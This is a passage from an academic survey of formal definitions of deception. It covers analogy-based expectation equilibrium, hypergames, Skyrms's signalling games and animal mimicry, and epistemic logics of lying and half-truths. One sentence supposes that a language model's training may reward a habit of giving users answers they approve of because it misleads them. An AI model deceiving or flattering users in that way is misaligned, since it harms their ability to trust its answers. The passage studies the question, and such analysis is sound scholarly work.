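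Over 1,000 encounters, she meets 500 people who are not manipulative, and all of them look her in the eye. Of the 500 manipulative people she meets, 100 want a favour, and these look her in the eye too. So 500 of the 600 people who make eye contact are not manipulative. If she relies on this record, her belief after eye contact is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.83,

and she grants the favour. But she only has favours to grant in 200 of these encounters, and in those everybody makes eye contact. The correct probability is 0.5, so she should refuse.

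She knows when someone wants a favour from her, but she mistakenly judges eye contact in that situation by what it means across all situations. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and pay too little attention to the circumstances. The manipulation works only while favours are fairly rare. If a favour were at stake in a fraction q of encounters, her belief would be 1/(1 + q), which falls below 0.7 once q exceeds about 0.43.

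If she understood the situation fully, manipulative people who want a favour would make eye contact only three times in seven in equilibrium. Her belief that someone who makes eye contact is not manipulative would then be 0.7, and she would grant the favour just often enough to offset the effort of making eye contact. Her belief would be correct, and manipulative people would gain nothing from the pretence. Ettinger and Jehiel, like Kartik and his colleagues, do not count this as deception. Sobel's definition does, because looking away would have revealed that the person was manipulative.

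### Analogy classes

Jehiel gives the current general formulation in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (2026). It starts from contingencies, each of which specifies who is about to move, the players' types and what has happened so far. Each player sorts all the contingencies into analogy classes, within which the mover always has the same actions available. The player knows only how people behave on average in each class.

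Let c stand for a contingency in class α, P(c) for the probability that play reaches it, and σ(c) for the probabilities of the actions that the mover actually takes there. The player's expectation for the class is

β(α) = Σ P(c) σ(c) / Σ P(c),

where both sums run over the contingencies in α. This is simply the average behaviour in the class, with more weight on situations that come up more often. An **analogy-based expectation equilibrium** is a set of strategies that meets two conditions. Every player's expectations satisfy this formula, and every player does what would be best if people behaved according to β(α) in every contingency of the class. One way to arrive at such expectations is to learn from records that lump different situations together.

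In the eye-contact example, the receiver has one class for manipulative people and one for everyone else. Manipulative people make eye contact in every encounter where they want something and in no other encounters, so she expects eye contact from them with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. She expects it from everyone else with probability 1. Both averages are accurate, and she combines them correctly by Bayes' rule. Her error comes entirely from applying the 0.2 average to encounters where manipulative people want something, when the true probability is 1.

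If each contingency has its own class, the player's expectations are correct everywhere and the concept reduces to an ordinary equilibrium. Making the classes coarser can also protect the receiver. If she kept one average for everyone, manipulative or not, she would expect eye contact from 60% of people. She would then learn nothing about a person's character from eye contact, and her belief would stay at 0.5. This kind of deception therefore requires a receiver who distinguishes between kinds of people but not between the situations they are in.

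### A worker on probation

Deception can also build up over time. Jehiel describes an employer who watches a new worker during a probation period and then decides whether to monitor the worker or leave them alone. Workers work when monitored but would rather slack when left alone. Some are impatient and care only about today, and the others are patient and plan ahead. The employer knows only how often each kind works on average over the whole job.

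Suppose, for example, that probation lasts 10 days and the rest of the job lasts 90, that half of all workers are patient, and that monitoring costs 40% of the value of a full day's work. In equilibrium, impatient workers slack throughout probation, so the employer monitors them and they work for the remaining 90 days. Patient workers work on 5 days of probation, which persuades the employer not to monitor them, and then do no work for the rest of the job. In total, they work 5 days out of 100, compared with 90 for impatient workers.

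The employer's records are accurate, but they make impatient workers look diligent because they don't show that these workers worked only when someone was watching. When a new worker works on 5 of the first 10 days, the employer compares this with the two averages and concludes that the pattern is about 24 times as likely to come from an impatient worker as from a patient one. The employer expects this worker to work on about 87% of the remaining days without monitoring, but the worker works on none of them. Working on only 4 days would not have been enough, because the employer would then have judged the pattern 7 times as likely to come from a patient worker.

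An employer who understood why people work would monitor everyone. The deceived employer calculates correctly and always acts in what they believe is their own interest, so they are a different kind of victim from Crawford's Believers. Such a player can do worse than a cautious one even in a zero-sum game. Ettinger and Jehiel construct a two-round example in which a player could limit its expected loss to about 7.8 by playing the ordinary equilibrium strategy. A player who reasons from coarse expectations instead has an expected loss of 10.

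Ettinger and Jehiel's *A Theory of Deception* (2010), the published version of the theory, applies it to bargaining. In one example, a house seller admits to small heating problems, which makes the seller look honest, and then claims that another buyer is interested.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested a similar tactic in the laboratory. Senders reported to receivers over several periods, one of which, the key period, mattered more than the rest. About a quarter of the time, senders whose interests were opposed to the receiver's told the truth until the key period and then lied. In the ordinary equilibrium, this tactic earns no more than the others senders use. In the experiment it earned the most, because most receivers who had not yet caught the sender lying were not on their guard in the key period. The data fit a model in which three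 quarters of the subjects reason coarsely.

### When the players see different games

Eye contact and probation mislead players who know which game they are playing. In a **hypergame**, players may be wrong about that as well. Peter Bennett developed the idea in the 1970s, originally for analysing conflicts after the event. As Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) define it in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, a hypergame is a set of players N together with a perceived game for each of them:

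H = (N, {G₁, …, Gₙ})

The game Gᵢ consists of the players that i thinks are taking part, the actions that i thinks each of them has, and the preferences that i thinks they hold over the outcomes. A player can leave out something real or include something that does not exist. In 1944, for example, the Germans' version of the game included an army that did not exist.

In a first-level hypergame, the players see different versions of the game, but none of them suspects this. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player realizes that others may see a different game and has some idea of what they see. At the third level, a player also considers what others believe about everyone else's version. More levels can be defined in the same way, but Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at three, partly because people rarely seem to reason further.

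Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the difference. Ann knows the usual game, but Ben thinks rock and paper are the only moves. In Ben's version, paper is always the better choice because it beats rock and ties with paper, so he plays paper and expects Ann to do the same.

If Ann assumes that Ben knows the usual game, this is a first-level hypergame. She plays each move a third of the time, which is the equilibrium strategy in her own game. Ben plays paper, so she wins with scissors, loses with rock and ties with paper, and breaks even on average. Ben is surprised whenever she plays scissors, which hypergame theorists call strategic surprise. If Ann instead knows what Ben is missing, this is a second-level hypergame. She can predict that he will play paper, and she wins by playing scissors.

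Ann has exploited Ben's misperception, but whether she has deceived him depends on how it arose. If he had never heard of scissors before they met, she did not deceive him in Carson's sense, because she did not cause his false belief. If she taught him the game and deliberately left scissors out, she did deceive him. Ettinger and Jehiel's definition separates the two cases in the same way, since it requires the deceiver both to induce the error and to take advantage of it. The hypergame is identical in both cases because it represents what each player perceives but not why. To represent deception as something Ann does, a theorist has to add an earlier stage in which her actions change the game that Ben sees.

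The usual equilibrium concept, hypergame Nash equilibrium, does not help much here because it requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every perceived game at once. In Ben's game the only equilibrium is for both to play paper, and in Ann's it is for both to randomize over three moves. No pair of strategies satisfies both, so the concept cannot account for Ann's winning move. That is reasonable, since Ben would hardly go on believing his version of the game after seeing scissors. The employer's error can last much longer, because nothing in the pooled records contradicts it.

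Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 49 studies that use hypergames in ways compatible with artificial agents, in fields such as cybersecurity, robotics and social simulation. Studies of deception mostly use graph-based models or models with several levels of perception. Much of this work remains theoretical, and researchers who implement hypergames often simplify them or flatten the levels. Few use the hypergame normal form, in which one player assigns probabilities to several hypotheses about how the opponent sees the game. Researchers also have no standard formal language for writing hypergames for artificial agents. Hypergames have therefore been more useful for describing deception than for building agents that detect or practise it.

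### What the theorist has to supply

The fake army shows how much a theorist must know to apply each approach. For Crawford's model, we need to know what rules people use for reading messages and how common each rule is. For Ettinger and Jehiel's, we need to know which past events the Germans grouped together. An army massing opposite a coast usually lands there, but that average would mislead anyone who applied it to an army the enemy wanted them to see. For a hypergame, we need to know the whole game as the Germans saw it, including the extra army.

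Crawford's inputs are the easiest to measure, at least in a laboratory, but they may change as players gain experience. The evidence for level-k thinking comes mainly from people's first attempts at a game, and with enough repetition, Crawford writes, "even amoebas can learn to play an equilibrium". He still thinks the simple rules could survive, because sophisticated players would become more common only until they no longer earned more than the others, and both kinds of player could then coexist. But at that point the sophisticated senders would no longer profit from fooling anyone. Crawford's rules also start from the literal meaning of a message, so they need accepted meanings, as Sobel's definition of lying does. Ettinger and Jehiel can do without accepted meanings, since eye contact does not state anything.

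With analogy classes, the theorist does not choose the false belief, because the figure of 0.83 follows from the classes and from how people behave. It changes predictably if favours become more common. The classes are a weaker point. As Jehiel says, the theorist simply assumes them in nearly all applications so far, and a different grouping can yield a different verdict about the same behaviour. He suggests that they might come from the form in which records reach people, from what people notice, or from their efforts to simplify what they have to learn. The first source leaves the theorist the least freedom. In one experiment by Jehiel and his colleagues, some subjects received past results pooled across two games and others received them separately, and their choices were largely in line with the theory.

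A hypergame can represent almost any mistake, including a mistake about which actions exist, which neither of the other models covers. But the analyst has to specify the false game in advance, and the basic definition doesn't explain how the player came to believe in it or how long that belief will last.

None of these models represents an intention to deceive separately, although Ettinger and Jehiel's verbal definition seems to require one. In their equations, manipulative people make eye contact because they gain from it. People who are not manipulative make eye contact in the same encounters, produce the same inflated belief of 0.83 and receive the same favour. We would not call them deceivers, because they make eye contact even when they have nothing to gain from it. Manipulative people look away in those encounters.

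## Can deception be defined without beliefs or intentions?

Fireflies find mates by flashing. Females of one genus, Photuris, can copy the flashes of females of another, Photinus, and eat the Photinus males that fly over to mate. Biologists call this deception, and they use the same word when capuchin monkeys raise false alarms to clear rivals away from food. But few people think a firefly has intentions about what another firefly believes, so the traditional definition does not cover the firefly's mimicry.

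Most researchers on animal deception replace intention with benefit. On this functional view, a sender deceives if it benefits from sending a misleading signal. *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (Fallis and Lewis, 2019) explains that the benefit separates deception from accident, as intention does in the traditional definition. If misleading others benefits the sender, natural selection or learning will keep the signal in use, so the receivers' continued mistakes are not a coincidence. The manipulative people in Ettinger and Jehiel's example fit this description.

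### Skyrms's definition

The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave the best-known formal version in his book *Signals* (2010). It uses probabilities in place of beliefs. Let P(q) be the probability of state q before any signal, and P(q | m) its probability once the sender has sent signal m. The information that m carries about q is

I(m, q) = log₂ [P(q | m) / P(q)].

This is 1 bit if the signal doubles the probability of q, −1 if the signal halves it, and 0 if the signal leaves it unchanged, as defending does in the war game when every sender defends. The probabilities depend only on how often senders use m in each state, so they are defined even if the receiver has no beliefs, as with a bacterium.

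For Skyrms, a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises that of a false one. It is deceptive if senders send it systematically and it benefits them at the receiver's expense. To measure benefit and expense, Skyrms compares each player's payoff with what it would have been if the receiver had known the state. Write R(m) for the receiver's response to m, B(q) for its best response if it knew q, and πₛ and πᵣ for the sender's and receiver's payoffs. In the reconstruction that Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, use, the conditions are

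- sender's benefit: πₛ(q, R(m)) > πₛ(q, B(q))
- receiver's loss: πᵣ(q, R(m)) < πᵣ(q, B(q))

Fallis and Lewis tell a story to go with one of Skyrms's games. The females of an imaginary species are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, each with probability 1/3. A female signals, and the male then chooses where to mate. The table gives the female's payoff first:

| Female | On land | In water | On the beach |
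|---|---|---|---|
| terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal and aquatic females use another. After the shared signal, land and water are each worth 5 to the male on average and the beach is worth 8, so he goes to the beach. These policies form an equilibrium.

An amphibious female's signal raises the probability of a false state, "terrestrial", from 1/3 to 1/2, or by about 0.58 bits. She gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get if the male knew what she was, and he gets 8 instead of 10. By Skyrms's definition she has deceived him, and a terrestrial female deceives him in the same way. Skyrms used games of this kind to argue, against Kant, that universal deception need not defeat itself.

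### How a sender can learn to lie

Senders do not have to understand any of this to end up deceiving. In the standard model of evolution, the replicator dynamics, the share p(A) of a population that follows policy A changes at the rate

p(A) × [U(A) − U],

where U(A) is the average payoff of that policy and U the average in the whole population. Policies that do better than average spread, whatever the reason for their success.

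Trial-and-error learning can work in much the same way. Skyrms (2008), in a draft of *Signals*, describes a sender with one urn for each state, containing a ball for each signal, and a receiver with one urn for each signal, containing a ball for each act. The players draw at random, and if the act suits the state, each adds another ball of the kind it drew. Mathematicians have proved that in the simplest game, with two equally likely states and shared interests, such players learn to communicate perfectly with probability one.

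Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, extended this model to explain the capuchins' false alarms. In the field study they draw on, these calls made dominant monkeys flee about 40% of the time, and when they did, the caller usually got more food. The simulation has two stages:

1. A predator is present half the time. The sender and receiver learn with urns, as above, that one signal goes with a predator and the other with safety. After a million rounds, the receiver's overall success rate was above 80% in nearly every run.
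2. Half of all rounds now offer a chance to steal food. The sender gets two more urns, one for rounds in which it could safely deceive (a chance to steal and no predator) and one for all other rounds. Each starts with one ball for signalling as usual and one for sending the predator signal regardless. If the receiver flees on a safe occasion, the sender adds two balls of the kind it drew.

After another million rounds, the sender's success rate at lying on safe occasions was about 90%, and it rarely lied on others. The predator signal usually kept its meaning, and the receiver did nearly as well as it could in 97% of runs. When opportunities to deceive were much more common, the lies eventually destroyed the signal's meaning. When opportunities were too rare, the sender was less likely to learn to tell the two kinds of occasion apart.

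The receiver is right to keep fleeing, because two in three alarms are real even if the sender lies whenever it safely can. A false alarm still misleads, because it lowers the probability that there is no predator from 1/2 to 1/3. Sobel's two-state example has the same probabilities, but his players know each other's policies, while the players here have only urns.

The functional account therefore covers some learning agents. The sender's urns record which draws were rewarded, much like the two probabilities that made up the trained sender in the war game. They don't represent what the receiver believes. The simulation explains less about where lying comes from, since Skyrms and Barrett gave the sender the option to send the predator signal and the ability to recognize a safe occasion. The sender only had to learn to use that signal on those occasions.

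### Half-truths and discounted signals

A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups. You lift the third cup and find nothing, so the probability that the ball is under the first rises from 1/3 to 1/2. By Skyrms's standard, you have been misled if the ball is under the second, although you have only ruled out a wrong answer. Fallis and Lewis use this case against Skyrms because the signal that terrestrial and amphibious females share changes the probabilities in the same way. The male correctly learns from the signal that the female is not aquatic.

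Godfrey-Smith (2012) makes a similar objection in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*. The female says less than she knows, but "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth". She would not be deceptive under Sobel's definition either if these are the only two signals, since the other one would have convinced the male that she was aquatic.

Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the probabilities as a whole less accurate. This is easy to check with two states, but with more, the answer can depend on how we measure accuracy. A reader's comment on the forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* is a good test. You are looking for something that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west of you, and you ask a witness who knows where it is. Two thirds of witnesses tell the truth and the rest point in the opposite direction. It is north of you, and your witness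 says "south".

The probability you assign to the true direction has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, because you know that the witness may be lying. But the probability you assign to "south" has risen to 2/3, so you walk the wrong way. Your beliefs have improved according to a logarithmic measure, which depends only on the probability of the true state. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for all four directions, gets worse, rising from 0.75 to 0.89. Fallis and Lewis don't choose between the two measures, but a definition that doesn't count this lie as deception is hard to accept.

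The forum post is about signals that receivers have learned to discount. Suppose that out of 600 patches of forest, 200 contain a mate, 100 contain a predator and 300 are empty. When the mimicry begins, few predators flash. If 5 of them flash along with all 200 mates, only about 2% of flashes come from predators, although predators occupy 17% of patches, so a predator's flash makes a predator seem less likely when one is there. Once all 100 predators flash, they produce a third of the flashes. A flash now doubles the probability of a mate and of a predator, and rules out only an empty patch, just as lifting the cup ruled out one hiding place. Fallis and Lewis accept that the flash used to be deceptive and is now merely "sneaky".

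This is an awkward conclusion about a textbook case of deception, and it depends on how we divide up the states. If the question is only whether there is a mate in the patch, a predator's flash still misleads, because it lowers the probability that there is none from 2/3 to 1/3. Another comment on the post describes a population in which 49% are good and truthful, 49% are evil and truthful, and 2% are evil liars. When a liar claims to be good, the probability of "evil liar" doubles to 4%, but the probability of "evil" drops from 51% to 4%.

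One reasonable rule would be to group states in which the receiver should do the same thing. A male should stay away from both predators and empty patches, so under this rule the flash misleads him. But the rule also makes Skyrms partly right about the mating game. Water is the male's best choice with both amphibious and aquatic females, and the amphibious female's signal lowers the probability that water is best from 2/3 to 1/2. With no signal, he would have chosen water and got 10 instead of 8.

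### Giving signals a meaning

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes uses of a signal that help sustain the practice of sending and responding to it from uses that would undermine that practice if they became more common. He calls the second kind deceptive. For example, male fireflies respond to flashes because real mates send them, and would stop if too many came from predators.

Fallis and Lewis reply with a variation on the mating game. Terrestrial females send signal 1 seven times in nine and signal 2 otherwise, and amphibious females do the reverse. The male goes to the beach after either signal. If amphibious females sent signal 2 more than eight times in nine, he would start taking its senders to the water. On this reading of Godfrey-Smith's test, amphibious females' use of signal 2 counts as deceptive because more of it would undermine the existing practice, even though it makes the male's beliefs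 more accurate.

Skyrms and Barrett take another approach by giving signals content that can be false. They derive a signal's meaning from the situations in which sender and receiver have common interests. "Wolf" means wolf because of the situations in which villagers and shepherds both want the flock protected, even if a boy often shouts it when there is no wolf. Likewise, the flash means "I am a Photinus female, ready to mate", and is false when a predator sends it, even if every male knows the risk. *Propositional content in signalling systems* (Birch, 2014) instead defines a signal's meaning as what it would convey at the nearest separating equilibrium.

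Skyrms and Barrett's method and Birch's can give the same signal different meanings. Suppose a sender uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2, and sends signals 2 and 3 almost equally often in state 3. Skyrms and Barrett say that signal 2 means state 3, because the sender uses it only in that state. On their reading of Birch, it could mean state 2, because the nearest separating equilibrium assigns it to that state. Skyrms and Barrett's method doesn't apply where sender and receiver never have common interests.

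These accounts give flashes meanings, like the accepted meanings of messages in Sobel's theory, but derive them from patterns of use. In Sobel's terms, a flash with false content is a lie, but a lie need not deceive anyone, so showing that the male is misled takes a further argument. In *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), Fallis and Lewis now think that an account of content can supply that argument, and they count mimicry as deception after all.

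### Deceit, accident and function

Requiring that the sender benefit is meant to rule out signals that mislead by accident, but Skyrms's measure of benefit does not always do this. In one of Fallis and Lewis's games, a sender gets 4 from a misleading signal and would get 0 if the receiver knew the state, so she benefits in Skyrms's sense, but she would get 12 from another signal that reveals nothing about the state. Selection would make the misleading signal rarer, and her use of it may well be a mistake.

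The measure can also miss real deception. In another game, amphibious females have to share a signal with aquatic ones, and the response earns them only 2. Passing as terrestrial would earn them 5. When two in seven do so, they earn more than the average of 2.9 for amphibious females, and the habit spreads. A male who gets the "terrestrial" signal from an amphibious female is misled, because it lowers the probability that she is amphibious from 1/3 to 2/9. Yet she does not benefit by Skyrms's standard, since a male who knew the truth would have given her 10. (Once all amphibious females send this signal, it no longer misleads by Fallis and Lewis's standard.)

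Martínez (*Deception as cooperation*, 2019) adds that Skyrms's definition counts some perfectly cooperative uses of a communication channel as deceptive. His objection extends to functional theories more generally.

Artiga and Paternotte drop benefit and harm from the definition. A white lie is still a lie, even though it helps the listener and sometimes harms the person telling it. They found no real cases of such helpful deception in other animals, but see no reason for a definition to exclude them. In their view, something is deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation and succeeds in doing so. The function can also be to keep the receiver from learning something.

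A trait's function, in this sense, is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. By this test, a capuchin that mistakes a shadow for a predator and calls out in good faith does not deceive. Alarm calls exist because enough of them were accurate, and this call has no separate function. The first firefly that got a meal by happening to flash like another species wasn't deceiving either.

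Artiga and Paternotte's account differs from others in its dependence on history. *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (McWhirter, 2016) bases deception on how a sender's use of a signal differs from its population's usual use, together with benefit and harm. A sudden mutation that made many animals misuse a call could meet these conditions immediately. Artiga and Paternotte would call the misuse a collective error until its misleading effect had helped it to persist. They think recent history is enough, so the trait doesn't have to be stable for long.

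On this view, the simulated capuchin's first lie is an accident, because the sender draws it from an urn with one ball of each kind. By the thousandth, lying is no longer accidental, because earlier successes have added balls that make it more likely. There is no obvious round at which the accident becomes deceit. The reward depends on whether the receiver flees and not on what it believes, so it is unclear at first which effect the sender has been rewarded for. But misinformation is still part of the explanation, since the receiver flees only because it has learned what the signal usually indicates. A loud bang that startled the receiver would have earned the same reward without misinforming it about predators.

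Misinformation is harder to define. If it means raising the probability of any false state, the definition still has the problem of the cups. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, therefore require the deceiver to have the function of causing a false representation in the receiver by partly copying something else. A stick insect deceives because its shape has the function of making predators represent it as a branch. Monarch and viceroy butterflies resemble each other and both taste bad. On this definition they do not deceive, because a bird that sees one cannot tell which it is but does not form a false representation.

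This classifies cases better, but it brings back something close to belief on the receiver's side. Artiga and Paternotte use "representation" very broadly, for any state that is about the world and can be accurate or inaccurate. Even so, whether bacteria can deceive one another depends on whether they have such states. Similarly, a receiver that flees when it draws a certain ball from its urn has a disposition to flee, but we would need a theory of representation to say whether it also represents a predator.

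Functional definitions of deception may still need intention to cover human lies. Natural selection and learning can give a function to a signal that senders use repeatedly, such as a flash or an alarm call, but a human lie may be a sentence nobody has said before. Artiga and Paternotte say that such a sentence gets its function from the speaker's intention. Krstić, in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), goes further and analyses human deception as behaviour whose function is to mislead, whether or not the person intends it. Language models constantly write new sentences, so functional accounts, including those written for AI systems, have to rely on the history of something more general than the sentence, such as a habit of giving users answers they will approve of. Training may have rewarded that habit because it misled people or because it was usually helpful, and a single false answer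 could come from either.

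## How do logic and symbolic AI define lying and deceiving?

Logicians define lying and deceiving with formulas that include beliefs and intentions, which functional theories try to avoid. This requires an exact definition of belief, which logicians usually give in terms of possible worlds.

A possible world is a complete way things might be. Suppose Alice tosses a coin and sees that it landed tails. Bob sees her look but cannot see the coin. We model this with two worlds, one with heads and one with tails. Bob considers both possible, while Alice considers only the second possible. An agent believes a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers possible, so Alice believes that the coin shows tails and Bob has no belief either way.

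Beliefs about beliefs work the same way. In the tails world Alice believes tails, and in the heads world she would believe heads. Bob considers only these two worlds possible, so he believes that Alice has the right answer, whichever it is.

### Lies, bullshit and half-truths

*A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) adds sets of worlds compatible with what each agent intends and sets compatible with what it communicates. With s for the sender and r for the receiver, Bₛ p means that the sender believes p, Iₛ p that the sender intends p, and Cₛᵣ p that the sender communicates p to the receiver. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". Operators can be stacked, so IₛBᵣ p means that the sender intends the receiver to believe p.

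| Term | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| sincere communication | Cₛᵣ p ∧ Bₛ p | The sender tells the receiver p and believes it. |
| intentional sincere communication | Cₛᵣ p ∧ Bₛ p ∧ IₛBᵣ p | The sender also intends the receiver to believe p. |
| lie | Cₛᵣ p ∧ Bₛ ¬p ∧ IₛBᵣ p | The sender tells the receiver p, believes p is false, and intends the receiver to believe it. |
| lie about truthfulness | Cₛᵣ p ∧ Bₛ ¬p ∧ IₛBᵣBₛ p | As for a lie, but the sender intends the receiver to believe that the sender believes p. |
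| bullshit | Cₛᵣ p ∧ ¬Bₛ p ∧ ¬Bₛ ¬p | The sender tells the receiver p without believing it true or false. |
| withholding information | ¬Cₛᵣ p ∧ Bₛ p ∧ Iₛ ¬Bᵣ p | The sender believes p, does not tell the receiver, and intends the receiver not to believe it. |

The formula for a lie expresses the traditional philosophical definition, which includes the intention to be believed. The category "lie about truthfulness" covers an odd case from Mahon. A crime boss who has discovered that one of his men is an undercover agent tells him that there are no informants in the organization. The boss can't expect the agent to believe this. He only wants the agent to think that the boss believes it.

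"Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk that is indifferent to the truth. A financial consultant paid by the hour may recommend a stock without any idea whether it is a good buy. If he worked on commission, he would also want the client to believe him, and Sakama and colleagues would call his recommendation intentional bullshit.

Withholding information also requires an intention, which distinguishes two cases that Sobel's definitions could not. The seller who hides a failed test wants to keep the buyer from finding out. The able worker who declines to pay for a degree does not want to keep employers ignorant, so she is not withholding information. But the formula cannot express a duty to speak, so it covers both a job applicant who hides a criminal record and a householder who won't tell a burglar where the jewellery is.

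A half-truth takes a longer formula, because the sender has to predict an inference. It concerns a true-seeming statement p and a false conclusion q:

- Cₛᵣ p ∧ Bₛ p ∧ IₛBᵣ p: the sender tells the receiver p, believes it, and wants the receiver to believe it;
- ¬BₛBᵣ q ∧ BₛBᵣ(p → q): the sender does not think that the receiver already believes q, but thinks that the receiver takes p to imply q;
- Bₛ ¬q ∧ ¬Cₛᵣ ¬q ∧ IₛBᵣ q: the sender believes that q is false, does not say so, and wants the receiver to believe q.

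Mary's answer fits this formula. She told John that Valentino had been ill for two weeks (p) so that he would conclude she had not seen Valentino (q).

People often lie about one thing to create a belief about another. A woman who falsely tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove may not care whether he believes that, as long as he believes she can't talk. Sakama and colleagues call this a lie with an objective. The sender must intend the receiver to believe the conclusion, but need not intend the receiver to believe the lie itself.

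Once the definitions are formulas, logicians can prove how they relate. A statement that the sender wants the receiver to believe is exactly one of sincere, a lie or intentional bullshit. A lie combined with a sincere statement is still a lie, but two pieces of bullshit can also combine into a lie. For example, a tipster might believe that at most one of two horses can win, but tell a client that the first will win and then tell the same client that the second will. The tipster has no belief about either claim separately, but believes that the two together are false, so the combined claim is a lie.

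Another theorem is that anyone who lies believes they are lying. It holds because agents in this logic always know what they believe and what they don't. For the same reason, nobody can bullshit about their own beliefs. This seems wrong for people, who sometimes profess a religious or political belief without being sure they hold it.

The formulas in the table come from a larger set of candidates. In *Logical Definitions of Lying* (2011), Sakama translated twelve philosophical definitions into a logic of belief and intention and compared them.

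### Bob's beliefs before and after

The formula for a lie leaves out what the receiver ends up believing. Sakama and colleagues do this on purpose, since a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Their logic also describes what the sender communicates, believes and intends at only a single moment. To show Bob changing his mind, we need a moment before the lie and another after it.

Dynamic epistemic logic provides both by treating an announcement as an operation that changes what agents consider possible. In the standard version, every announcement is true and everyone accepts it, conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls unrealistic in many everyday situations. The operation deletes all worlds in which the announcement is false. If Alice said "heads" when the coin showed tails, the operation would delete the real world.

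In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, van Ditmarsch (2011) keeps all the worlds in the model and changes only which of them the receiver considers possible. When Alice says "heads", Bob stops considering possible any world in which she does not believe the coin landed heads. This rules out the tails world, where she believes tails. Alice's own beliefs about the coin do not change.

| | Before Alice says "heads" | After |
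|---|---|---|
| The real world | tails | tails |
| Worlds Alice considers possible | tails | tails |
| Worlds Bob considers possible | heads, tails | heads |
| What Bob believes about the coin | nothing either way | it shows heads |
| What Bob believes about Alice | she has the right answer | she believes it shows heads |

Bob now has a false belief, because he no longer counts the real world among the possible ones. He also has a false belief about Alice, and another about their relationship, since he thinks they now agree about the coin.

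Van Ditmarsch defines three kinds of announcement by what the sender believes beforehand. An announcement of p is truthful if the sender believes p, lying if the sender believes ¬p, and bluffing if the sender believes neither. (Bluffing is therefore close to what Sakama and colleagues call bullshit, and has little to do with Sobel's bluffs.) The receiver's beliefs change in the same way each time. If [lie p] q means that q holds after the lie that p, and [truth p] q means that q holds after a truthful announcement of p, then

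[lie p] Bᵣ q ↔ (Bₛ ¬p → Bᵣ [truth p] q).

The receiver treats a lie as if it were the truth. Whenever the sender can lie that p, the receiver will believe q after the lie if and only if it already believes that q would hold after a truthful announcement of p.

"Truthful" here means only that the sender believes the announcement. Steffi was truthful when she told Paul that there was no philosophy talk on Friday, because she believed it, but he ended up with the same false belief that a lie would have given him.

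This logic can also handle lies about beliefs, which are hard to follow without it. Anne and Bill each receive a whole number, starting from 0, and know that the two numbers are consecutive. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. The conversation goes as follows:

1. Anne says truthfully that she does not know Bill's number. This rules out that she has 0, because then she would know that he has 1.
2. Bill lies that he knows Anne's number. Anne thinks that he has 1 or 3. With a 1 he could have worked out her number from what she said, and with a 3 he couldn't, so she concludes that he has 1.
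3. Anne says that she knows Bill's number. She is mistaken, but she is not lying.
4. Bill now works out that Anne has 2, because with a 4 she would have seen through his lie.

At this point Bill does know Anne's number, so what he said in step 2 has become true.

If Anne had instead first claimed to know Bill's number, he would have caught her lying. He knows that she has 2 or 4, and she couldn't work out his number from either. When Bill keeps only the worlds in which Anne's claim is sincere, he has none left. Any statement is then true in every world he considers possible, so he believes everything, including contradictions.

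Van Ditmarsch therefore distinguishes three kinds of receiver. A credulous one accepts every announcement, even if this makes its beliefs inconsistent. A sceptical one rejects an announcement if it already believes the opposite. The third revises its beliefs, giving up as much as it must to accept the announcement. For example, in the film *The Invention of Lying*, a man with $300 in his account tells a bank clerk that he has $800, and she concludes that something must be wrong with her computer. In *Extending Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Express Misinformation*, Chow (2020) builds two further logics in which receivers of misinformation keep their beliefs consistent.

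For most purposes, a sceptical or revising receiver is more realistic than a credulous one. But even a sceptical receiver believes anything that does not contradict what it already believes, so Bob would believe whatever Alice told him about the coin.

### From lying to deceiving

Deceiving Bob takes more than lying to him and his having a false belief, because the lie has to produce the belief. Barry O'Neill's definition of deception, which Sakama and colleagues discuss, shows what goes wrong without this condition. On his account, the sender deceives the receiver if

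IₛBᵣ p ∧ Bₛ ¬p ∧ Bᵣ p.

Under O'Neill's formula, a sender deceives a receiver about p if the sender believes p is false but wants the receiver to believe it, and the receiver does. Suppose a shopkeeper believes her rival is open on Mondays but wants you to think he is closed, and you think so because you misread the sign on his door. The formula counts this as deception, even though she did nothing to cause your belief.

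Sakama and colleagues add a causal arrow to their logic, where p ⇒ q means that q is a consequence of p. Each form of dishonesty then has a successful version:

- deception by lying: the lie that p ⇒ Bᵣ p
- deception by bullshitting: intentional bullshit that p ⇒ Bᵣ p
- deception by withholding information: withholding p ⇒ Bᵣ ¬p
- deception by half-truth: the half-truth that p, meant to suggest q ⇒ Bᵣ q

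The arrow also covers a lie that maintains a receiver's existing false belief, and it explains why hiding a newspaper that reports an earthquake is not always deceptive. The person who hides it withholds the news, but deceives the would-be reader only if that reader concludes that there was no earthquake.

These formulas do not require the receiver's new belief to be false. The second formula counts it as deception if a salesperson who knows nothing about a product says it is excellent, the customer believes this, and the product is excellent. That conflicts with Carson's definition and with Sakama and colleagues' own informal one. Adding ¬p to the formula would solve the problem. Another of Sakama's definitions does require a false belief, as Fowler, Thieme and Licato report in *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes*. That definition builds on van Ditmarsch's announcements, and the false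 belief must result from the receiver taking the sender to be truthful.

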